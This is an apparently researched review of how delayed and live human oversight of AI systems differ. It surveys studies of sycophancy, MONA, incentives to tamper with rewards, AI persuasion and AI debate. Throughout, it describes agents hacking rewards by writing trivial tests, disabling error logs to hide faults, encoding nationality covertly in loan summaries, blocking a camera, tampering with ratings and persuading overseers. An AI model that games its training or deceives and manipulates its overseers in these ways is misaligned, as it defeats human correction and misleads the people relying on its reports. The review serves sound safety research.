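The episode is weaker evidence for delayed ratings than that phrase suggests. OpenAI changed several things at once and describes the user ratings only as a likely contributor. It also didn't compare early ratings with later ones from the same users. Expert testers who talked with the model gave an earlier warning than the average user rating did. Before the release, some of them thought its behaviour was slightly off, while users in a small trial liked it. One of OpenAI's remedies was to give such interactive testing more weight.

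### When users have acted on the advice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, provides the largest body of evidence from real use. It examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300.

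Sharma and colleagues studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than the average.

The pattern changed when the text suggested that harm had already happened. Some users, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then written that it "wasn't me". The share of thumbs up fell well below average for distorted actions and moral judgements but stayed above average for distorted beliefs. Some users with distorted beliefs had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, but most still believed what Claude had confirmed and did not recognise the consequences they had seen as evidence of bad advice.

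These results fit the idea that people rate bad advice lower once they know how it turned out, but they can't establish it. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, not two ratings by the same person. Their classifier also relied partly on expressions of regret to identify harm, and a user who expresses regret is likely to press thumbs down anyway. A user who sends a message, sees it go badly and comes back to complain has gained both distance and knowledge, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that they tend to rate conversations that went especially well or badly.

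Users' favourable ratings do not show that every training method rewards disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The share of selected replies that were disempowering did not change substantially when there were more replies to choose from. A preference model trained with broader aims than user approval may therefore avoid favouring disempowering replies, although this one did little to discourage them either.

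### Asking again days or weeks later

The most direct test would be to have people rate the same advice twice, weeks apart, and vary how much they learn in between. Several recent trials follow people for long enough but measure other things at the end.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Participants rated the conversation immediately, and about 95 percent returned two to three weeks later. By then, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the assistant's advice, but their well-being had not improved more than the control group's. They had some distance from the conversation and some experience of the results, but the follow-up asked about their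 well-being and what they had done and did not ask them to rate the conversation again. The study shows that advice can be persuasive without bringing a lasting benefit, but not whether participants later thought less of the advice.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant talked to it every other day. People rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than the neutral one in session after session. By the end, however, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

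The difference is small, but it didn't show in the participants' own ratings. They had up to three weeks to notice what the earlier conversations were doing to them, and still rated each new one highly. However, they gave each rating straight after a conversation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of waiting before rating or of knowing the results.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days and surveyed them after each session. Repeated contact changed how competent, useful and close the model seemed, more than personalisation did. By the fifth day people had spent more time with the model, so their ratings do not show how time away from it would affect their judgement. To measure that, researchers would have to leave a gap without contact between the conversation and the rating.

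### What late ratings cost

Late ratings arrive after many users have acted on the advice. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within four days of starting the release, so a survey two weeks after each conversation would have produced its first results after the model was gone. Developers also lose respondents during the wait. Luettgau's team recruited paid volunteers through Prolific, a website for research participants, but most users of a commercial assistant have no comparable reason to return. Sharma and colleagues point out that users who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

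Users who do return to rate an answer may not know what caused the result. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K, but a relationship can fail for many reasons besides a badly worded message. Suppose good advice leads to a good outcome 60 percent of the time and bad advice 50 percent of the time. An individual rating would then mostly reflect luck, and a developer would need nearly 400 outcomes for each kind of advice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

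Even a long study can fail to show what caused a change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of Fang and colleagues' four-week experiment on chatbot use. The researchers didn't randomly assign how much each person used the chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether heavier use had caused the changes associated with it. Following people beyond a single session can separate brief relief from lasting benefit, but a fair comparison also needs a measurement from before the conversation and a suitable control group.

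Some users never learn the result. In the human study by Liang and colleagues, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. A shopper whom an assistant wrongly talks out of a good purchase sees nothing to regret, so training on hindsight ratings could favour an assistant that is too discouraging. Coding agents can also benefit when users don't see the result. If an agent deletes a test from the invoicing software, the page may run well for months before the fault the test would have caught occurs. A developer who rates the change after a week without problems would reward the deletion.

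## Rating an action before its consequences are known

A late rating depends on the evidence that reaches the rater, and an agent that takes many steps may be able to change that evidence. Suppose the invoicing agent switches off the software's error log on Monday and makes a careless change on Tuesday. A week later the log is empty, so a developer who judges the work by its results gives it a high score. If training credits that score to every step, the agent learns to switch off the log. A developer who rated Monday's step that same day would probably have marked it down, even without guessing what the agent stood to gain.

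Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) therefore propose the reverse of hindsight feedback in *MONA*. Overseers would rate each action by the results they expect from it, and training would ignore the actual results.

### Which facts an agent has reason to control

Their argument uses a method that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed in *Agent Incentives* for finding control incentives. The method starts with a causal influence diagram, which has one node for the agent's decision and others for facts about the world and for the agent's utility, which in training is its reward. An arrow joins two nodes if one directly affects the other.

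One example is a system that chooses posts to show a user and earns reward for clicks. In the diagram, arrows run from the posts to the clicks, from the posts to the user's opinions, and from the opinions to the clicks. A control incentive over a fact is possible if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that fact, to the reward. Here a path runs through the user's opinions, so the system may gain by showing polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

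A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If opinions had no effect on clicks, the system would gain nothing by changing them. But without a path there can be no incentive, so developers can remove an incentive by changing what the reward depends on. In the invoicing case, a path runs from switching off the log, through the empty log, to the rating a week later. Waiting a month instead of a week leaves the path in place, but making the rating final on Monday removes it.

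### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at step i learns to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γ × r(i+1) + γ² × r(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

r_I(i) + r_A(i)

The first term, r_I, is any reward the action earns immediately. The second, r_A, is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is "myopic" because it excludes later rewards, though the overseer considers the future when giving approval.

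Suppose an agent writes tests for the invoicing page and then writes a fix, which earns a score for passing those tests. A reviewer gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.6. The agent's fix would score 0.5 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. With no discounting (γ = 1), ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is 1.6, compared with 1.3 for the thorough ones. MONA trains the first step on the reviewer's score alone, so it favours the thorough tests.

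Theorem 3.1 in the paper gives the general result that a MONA agent, when it acts, has a control incentive over the state its action immediately produces and over the two rewards for that step, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has control incentives over the later ones too. The proof traces causal paths from the action to the rewards. In ordinary training, each state affects the next, and every state leads to a reward that counts. Under MONA, only the current step's rewards count, so no path through a later state leads to a reward that counts.

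Farquhar and colleagues point out that rating an action before its consequences are known does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent could stumble into a hack whose early steps happen to look good to the overseer, or it could have learned a goal other than reward.

### Slow approval is allowed, but observed outcomes are not

The theorem assumes that later events don't affect the approval, so the overseer should not use the action's actual result. The theorem sets no limit on how long the overseer may think. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects could produce the approval, even if they take far too long to use while an agent is working. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer rates it, although this gives it another chance to mislead.

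The paper ranks several ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides on the approval | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task | The agent can learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the plan |
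| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well without calling it a hack |
| Finishes the task and uses the resulting score | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the score | Any hack that works in the simulator can earn approval |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world and uses the score | The method is now the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

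An overseer can approve a hack even when relying on a forecast, as the prediction market shows. Traders make money by predicting the score correctly, so if they notice that an agent has prepared a hack, they have a reason to bet that it will succeed. An overseer who sees only the market price would then approve the action.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks. Both methods received the same feedback within each task, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let rewards from later steps influence earlier ones.

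In the test-writing task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

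Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests. For a number-sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, on an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Overall, it earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

This success may be partly due to the grader. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the grading model probably had a slight preference for fuller tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. If the reviewer in the earlier example gave both sets of tests 0.8, the agent would have no reason under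 MONA to write the thorough ones. Lindner thinks people would usually give the groundwork for a hack a lower rating because it looks odd. MONA therefore needs a reviewer who rates honest first steps slightly higher, even if that reviewer can't recognise the hack.

In the loan task, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A separate model penalised references to nationality in the rewritten text.

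The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 and almost never incurred the penalty, because its summaries conveyed nationality indirectly. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference. A loan officer reading the ordinary agent's summaries the next morning would probably have missed the problem, since even the monitoring model penalised almost none of them.

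The monitor doesn't seem to have caused this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality indirectly. They suspect Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The camera task took place on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. But the agent earned a point for every box it pushed in, so it could block the camera with one box and then score twice. The researchers based the approval on a policy that did the task as intended, and added random errors to imitate an imperfect overseer.

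With accurate approval, the MONA agent did the task without blocking the camera, while agents that optimised over more steps learned to block it. With larger errors in the approval, an agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which it did so without hacking. They also started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA removed the habit. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the hack.

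### When approval came from playing the task forward

The researchers also used the loan task to test directly the effect of rating with hindsight. They passed the agent's summary to a second model, which stayed fixed throughout training, instead of asking a model to judge it. The second model accepted or rejected the loan, and the score of its decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but it hacked the reward again by writing summaries that led the second model to decide by nationality.

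The causal diagram shows why. A path now ran from the summary, through the fixed model's decision, to the approval. Cutting off later rewards couldn't remove this path, because the later decision had become part of the reward for the first step. The agent could exploit the way another model read its text, so it didn't need to cooperate with its future self.

This test is a serious warning about simulated outcomes, but it doesn't show that every outcome is misleading. The score was faulty because it rewarded decisions that followed nationality, and a person who noticed the discrimination in the outcomes could have given them a low rating. The test does show that when the first step is rated in hindsight, a fault in the outcome measure can distort that rating, even if the agent learns from only one step at a time.

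The hindsight method of Liang and colleagues leaves a similar path open, because the simulated customer acts on the assistant's advice.

### A reproduction with learned approvers

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the camera task to see what happens when the approval comes from a trained model. Heath first checked the results the DeepMind team released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. This check confirms the published result, but it used the original team's data rather than a new training run.

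Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would lead to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
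|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath tried most configurations only once. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole has little opportunity to push in a second. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back. The classifiers also had to learn to recognise hacks, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which the overseer can't.

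### Asking about an action the agent did not take

MONA stops an agent from preparing future hacks, but an action can also corrupt its own rating. As a precaution, the agent can describe each action to a person, who rates it before the agent carries it out. The action then can't interfere with its rating, but someone has to be present throughout the run.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes a method that lets the supervisor respond later. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating. Like the counterfactual Oracle, the method separates the output that affects the world from the one that earns the reward.

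The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, whatever action the supervisor is rating:

observed rating = true rating + c

where c depends on the state of the world but not on the question. Suppose repairing a fault deserves a rating of 5, while breaking into the rating system deserves 2 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it sees 5 for the repair and 12 for the break-in, so it learns to break in. With separate draws, a break-in raises the rating of either action by 10. The agent sees 15 for the repair or 12 for the break-in if it has just broken in, and 5 or 2 if it hasn't. The repair is ahead by 3 either way.

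Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stored each rating, and the agent could change it by moving the blocks. A network that had learned the task with secure rewards gave the ratings in place of a human supervisor. The results below are from their most successful version.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
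|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from having the agent optimise approval one step at a time. Such an agent didn't go looking for the blocks, but it tampered with them if it met them on its way to the apples. Asking about a separate action reduced tampering to the level of an agent that gained nothing from tampering. The agent evaded the detector by learning to move the blocks in small stages.

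The assumption that corruption affects the ratings of all actions equally is doubtful for manipulation. An agent that writes a persuasive note in favour of deleting tests raises the rating for deleting tests in particular. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that these violate the assumption, but suspect the method could still work if they are rare enough. The supervisor's job is also harder, because they must imagine the effects of an action the agent didn't take.

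### Judging the steps or judging the result

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) make a related argument about language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Outcome-based feedback applies to the final result, while process-based feedback applies to each step. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction may gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, an action could still change their preferences, but the change wouldn't raise that action's own reward.

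The paper doesn't test this argument about tampering. Its experiments use school mathematics problems, where a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A model trained to imitate complete worked solutions got 22.3 percent of the answers wrong, and a model trained only on whether its answers were correct got 23.5 percent wrong. But among solutions with a correct answer, 11.4 percent of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 19.8 percent of the second's. Annotators often disagreed about individual steps, so these last two figures are rough.

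Mathematics is a fairly easy case for outcome feedback, since faulty steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other tasks, a bad step can make the result look better, as when manipulation raises reported satisfaction. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where outcomes can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

But rating each step isn't enough by itself. In the DeepMind experiments, the ordinary agents also received a rating for their first step, and they still learned to hack because training added the later reward to that rating. A company that scores every change its agent makes but trains the agent on the total still gives it an incentive to prepare a hack early.

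### What an agent can gain within one step

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the overseer. Under the theorem, the overseer's approval is one of the things an agent has reason to control, so the agent can gain by making a bad action look good. For example, MONA does not protect against flattery that works within one reply. BoMAI, the system in a sealed room, has the same weakness.

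The test-writing agent sometimes found another way to cheat in one step, by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Lindner told Filan that one-step hacks should be easier to detect and fix, because an agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten.

How much protection this provides depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately. Suppose a coding agent works all night, and training treats the whole run as one step with one rating in the morning. Switching off the log and making the careless change would then belong to the same step, so MONA would no longer separate them. To keep them separate, reviewers would have to rate smaller actions, each without knowing how the rest of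 the night went.

Rating actions before their consequences are known would also mean losing some good ideas. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer rating it in advance would probably have rated it poorly. MONA can still improve on human performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that an expert could expect after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. But they expected MONA to reduce performance, and in 2025 they didn't recommend it for existing systems, whose risks they considered limited.

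### Foresight against hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly disagree with Liang and colleagues about how to address excessive agreement with users. They classify it as a single-step problem, and would rather help overseers judge difficult work than show them outcomes. They believe this will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. However, their experiments don't test their method combined with this kind of help, and people are often poor at predicting the results of advice.

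The television shopper illustrates the case for hindsight. More time to think may not help a shopper who believes the false claim about 8K resolution and lacks the fact that would correct it. Once the television arrives, the shopper can check its resolution, which nothing the assistant said can change.

An overseer can fail to foresee an action's consequences even when trying to think about the long term. Filan asked Lindner about an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which imagines an AI writing a book one paragraph at a time. A reader rating the first paragraph has to imagine the rest. If they expect a book that sells well, and don't realise that it would be propaganda for AI, they will reward the first step towards it, so the agent needs no reward from later steps.

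The error log example illustrates why foresight can help. By the time a developer sees the results, the agent has already removed the evidence of failure. A reviewer who considers only the first action just has to judge it a poor idea, which is easier than uncovering the whole plan. The test-writing experiment suggests that even an imperfect reviewer can sometimes do this.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they tested different situations. Liang and colleagues found that hindsight helped when the assistant gave advice about products whose features it couldn't change, while Farquhar and colleagues found that foresight helped in tasks where early actions could corrupt later scores. A developer could reasonably use both, letting outcomes count only where the agent can't interfere with the evidence. For the invoicing software, that might mean keeping the error log on a server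 the agent can't reach. The log would still have to record the failures that matter, or the agent could earn a good rating for work that fails in other ways.

The length of the wait doesn't determine which kind of feedback a developer gets. A research team could study a proposed change for three weeks and still be giving foresight feedback, because nobody has run the change. For a company that reads its agent's work each morning, moving the review to the afternoon matters less than whether the reviewer can see the error log and whether the agent could have disabled that log.

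## Persuasion and debate when the judge converses and when the judge only reads

A reviewer who can see an untouched error log still has to read the agent's own account of its work. Under live oversight, the agent can revise that account as the reviewer reacts, while under delayed inspection it gets one attempt. Delay offers more protection the more an AI system's influence comes from the exchange rather than from the text alone.

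If the developer in the invoicing case objects to deleting the test because some customers still use an old invoice format, the agent knows which doubt to answer. An agent that writes its summary in advance has to guess what the reader will object to. If it answers many possible objections, it may raise doubts the reader didn't have.

Most experiments on this subject measure changes of opinion, usually about politics, and don't distinguish good reasons from manipulation. They can therefore show how much influence a conversation adds, but not whether that influence misleads people. Experiments on AI debate come closer to showing whether people are misled, because their questions have right answers.

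### Conversation against a fixed message

The largest direct comparison comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Other participants instead read a single 200-word persuasive message.

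A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than its written message did, or 41 percent more. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These figures imply that the written messages moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10, so people who only read a message moved roughly two-thirds as far.

Even this gap may overstate what the exchange itself adds, because a seven-turn conversation has room for many more arguments than a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded best when they supplied many checkable facts, and each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. A longer message might therefore have closed part of the gap.

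They also tested whether it helps a model to know about the person in advance. In some conversations, the model started with the participant's rating of the statement and their written explanation for the rating, which is much of what a live persuader would have to find out. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across the methods they tried, and no method added more than 1 point. This counts against the idea that conversation works mainly by revealing a person's doubts, though an explanation written at the start doesn't include doubts that occur to people as they listen.

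Other studies have found less difference between talking and reading. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that interacting with an AI persuades people much more than a single generic message does. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites one experiment in which written paragraphs shifted opinions as much as a live conversation did. It also cites an experiment on environmental advocacy in which neither format significantly changed people's reported behaviour.

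*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight one-shot conditions and four interactive ones in how persuasive AI was relative to human persuaders. This measure would show no difference between the formats if conversation made people and AI systems more persuasive by the same amount, however large.

Having people read an AI system's output instead of conversing with it seems to reduce its influence on their political opinions by about a third at most. The rest would remain even if they read the output the next morning.

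### Long answers and fast replies

Newer models are more persuasive than trained people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Their conversations shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI's shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a children's charity.

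One of these experiments kept the conversation but limited the AI's speed and reply length. Normally the AI answered in under a second and wrote 294 words per reply. The researchers limited one version to roughly the debaters' pace, with replies of about 55 words after a 92-second pause. Its conversations had almost as many turns as before, so it could still respond to doubts. But its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, the same as that of debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

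Much of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it writes, and an agent can write just as much in a finished report. To weaken this influence, a company could limit the length of its agent's summaries, whether people read them live or later.

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show what effect slower replies alone would have. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. A developer who reads at their own pace has that opportunity, but may not use it if they have twenty summaries to get through.

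Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied, and inaccurate claims were associated with feeling well informed as strongly as accurate ones were. So a reviewer's feeling of having learned a lot from a summary is little reason to trust it. To catch a false claim, the reviewer has to compare it with something else, such as the session log.

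### Remarks in passing and open argument

People in these experiments agreed to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by a chatbot during ordinary use. They built a chatbot with features similar to those of commercial assistants and randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions after a month of use. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified version for the same eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

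The covert version shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. In support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

The covert arguments rarely reached people. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy, 40 percent of the covert group never encountered the subject. But this explains only part of the arguments' weaker effect. Among people who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below that of the open conversation. Covert conversations had a median of 54 words in passages naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open ones.

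A developer who approves an agent's steps has to consider the agent's reasons, whereas a user can ignore a remark about basic income. In this respect, both live oversight and reading a summary to approve it resemble the open conversation, so the weak effect of covert persuasion is little reassurance about either.

The study suggests that an agent would have difficulty influencing people through asides alone. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could detect it. A company that uses live oversight could similarly have someone else read the approval conversations afterwards.

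### When the overseer pushes back

An overseer who argues with a live system may make it argue harder. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

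When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and friendly appeals to their partnership. The researchers recommend checking answers outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise them, and a reviewer can do both after an agent has stopped.

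Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the study used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of what the researchers call persuasion may have been a reasonable defence of a reasonable choice. The study examined GPT-4's replies in live conversations, so it can't show whether they persuaded the consultants more than a written report would have.

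Other overseers may not push back enough. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more easily persuaded. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they may have seen little point in trying to change it.

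These two studies suggest that people may not use the chance to ask questions, which is supposed to be an advantage of live oversight, and that asking questions can lead to more persuasion.

### Does waiting help?

The wait before reading does not weaken the agent's arguments. A summary that sits in a queue all weekend is just as persuasive when the developer first reads it on Monday. For its influence to fade, the developer would have to wait between reading and deciding, for example by reading the summary on Monday and giving a verdict on Tuesday or later.

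AI persuasion fades, but some of it lasts for months. Velez and colleagues measured this in a side experiment that paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The other figures in the table come from the two sets of political experiments.

| Type of conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the initial effect left |
|---|---|---|
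| Favourable chat about social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| GPT-4o on politics (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI on UK policy (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders on UK policy (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 5%, too little to detect |

None of these follow-ups took place the next morning. The only hint about shorter periods comes from the covert experiment. The covert version's effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the basic-income argument within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal, since the participants' own behaviour determined which group they were in.

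Good arguments fade as well as bad ones. A developer who forgets a misleading excuse by Tuesday may also forget a sound explanation of why the test was obsolete. Waiting improves the verdict only if it weakens bad arguments more than good ones, which probably requires the developer to think about the arguments while waiting.

In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested whether thinking has this effect. They showed news headlines to 1,635 people, who first judged each one under time pressure while holding something else in memory. The participants could then reconsider each answer for as long as they liked. After reconsidering, they believed false headlines less, but their belief in true headlines did not fall.

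This is encouraging for delayed inspection, but participants did the extra thinking moments after their first answer. The experiment therefore supports giving reviewers time to concentrate, and did not test leaving a summary unread overnight. People also know something about politics before they read a headline, whereas a developer with no independent information about an agent's change may have little to reason with.

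Waiting can also make a misleading message more effective. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported an experiment in which students read articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. Immediately afterwards, the articles changed more opinions when attributed to a trusted source. Four weeks later, this difference had disappeared. The trusted sources had lost influence and the distrusted ones had gained it, apparently because people remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect.

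Persuasion doesn't always grow over time. A 2004 review by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it grew when both the argument and the reason to doubt that argument had made a strong first impression. It grew more when people learned of the reason for doubt after reading the message.

Something similar could happen to a developer who reads a convincing summary, hears that the agent has exaggerated before, and decides two weeks later. To guard against this, a company could put the warning above the summary and show it again when the developer decides.

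However, readers may have little initial doubt about an AI's message, and so little to forget. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have not found that AI labels make a message less persuasive, and Tomaino's participants gave way more easily when they believed their partner was an AI. The sleeper effect would matter more if reviewers had a specific warning about the agent than if they only knew an AI had written the text.

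### Two AI systems before one judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their overseers. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. If training rewards the winner, each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them all alone. Irving and colleagues assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

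Debate matters for delayed inspection because an opponent can question the system in the judge's place. In the invoicing case, a second system could object to the deleted test and the first could answer. The developer would then read the finished exchange, and neither system would have learned anything about the developer's doubts.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI system argues for a single answer, often the wrong one. Consultancy resembles ordinary oversight of an agent that reports on its own work.

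The early experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. The judges could ask questions, and chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who answered without a debate.

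Some of this benefit came from the quotations. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence from a story the judge can't see gives the judge evidence, as any honest adviser could. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

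Code review falls between these cases. A developer can open any file the agent changed, but often won't have time to read them all, so a critic that points to the right line can be almost as useful as one that reveals a hidden text.

### Judges who question and judges who read

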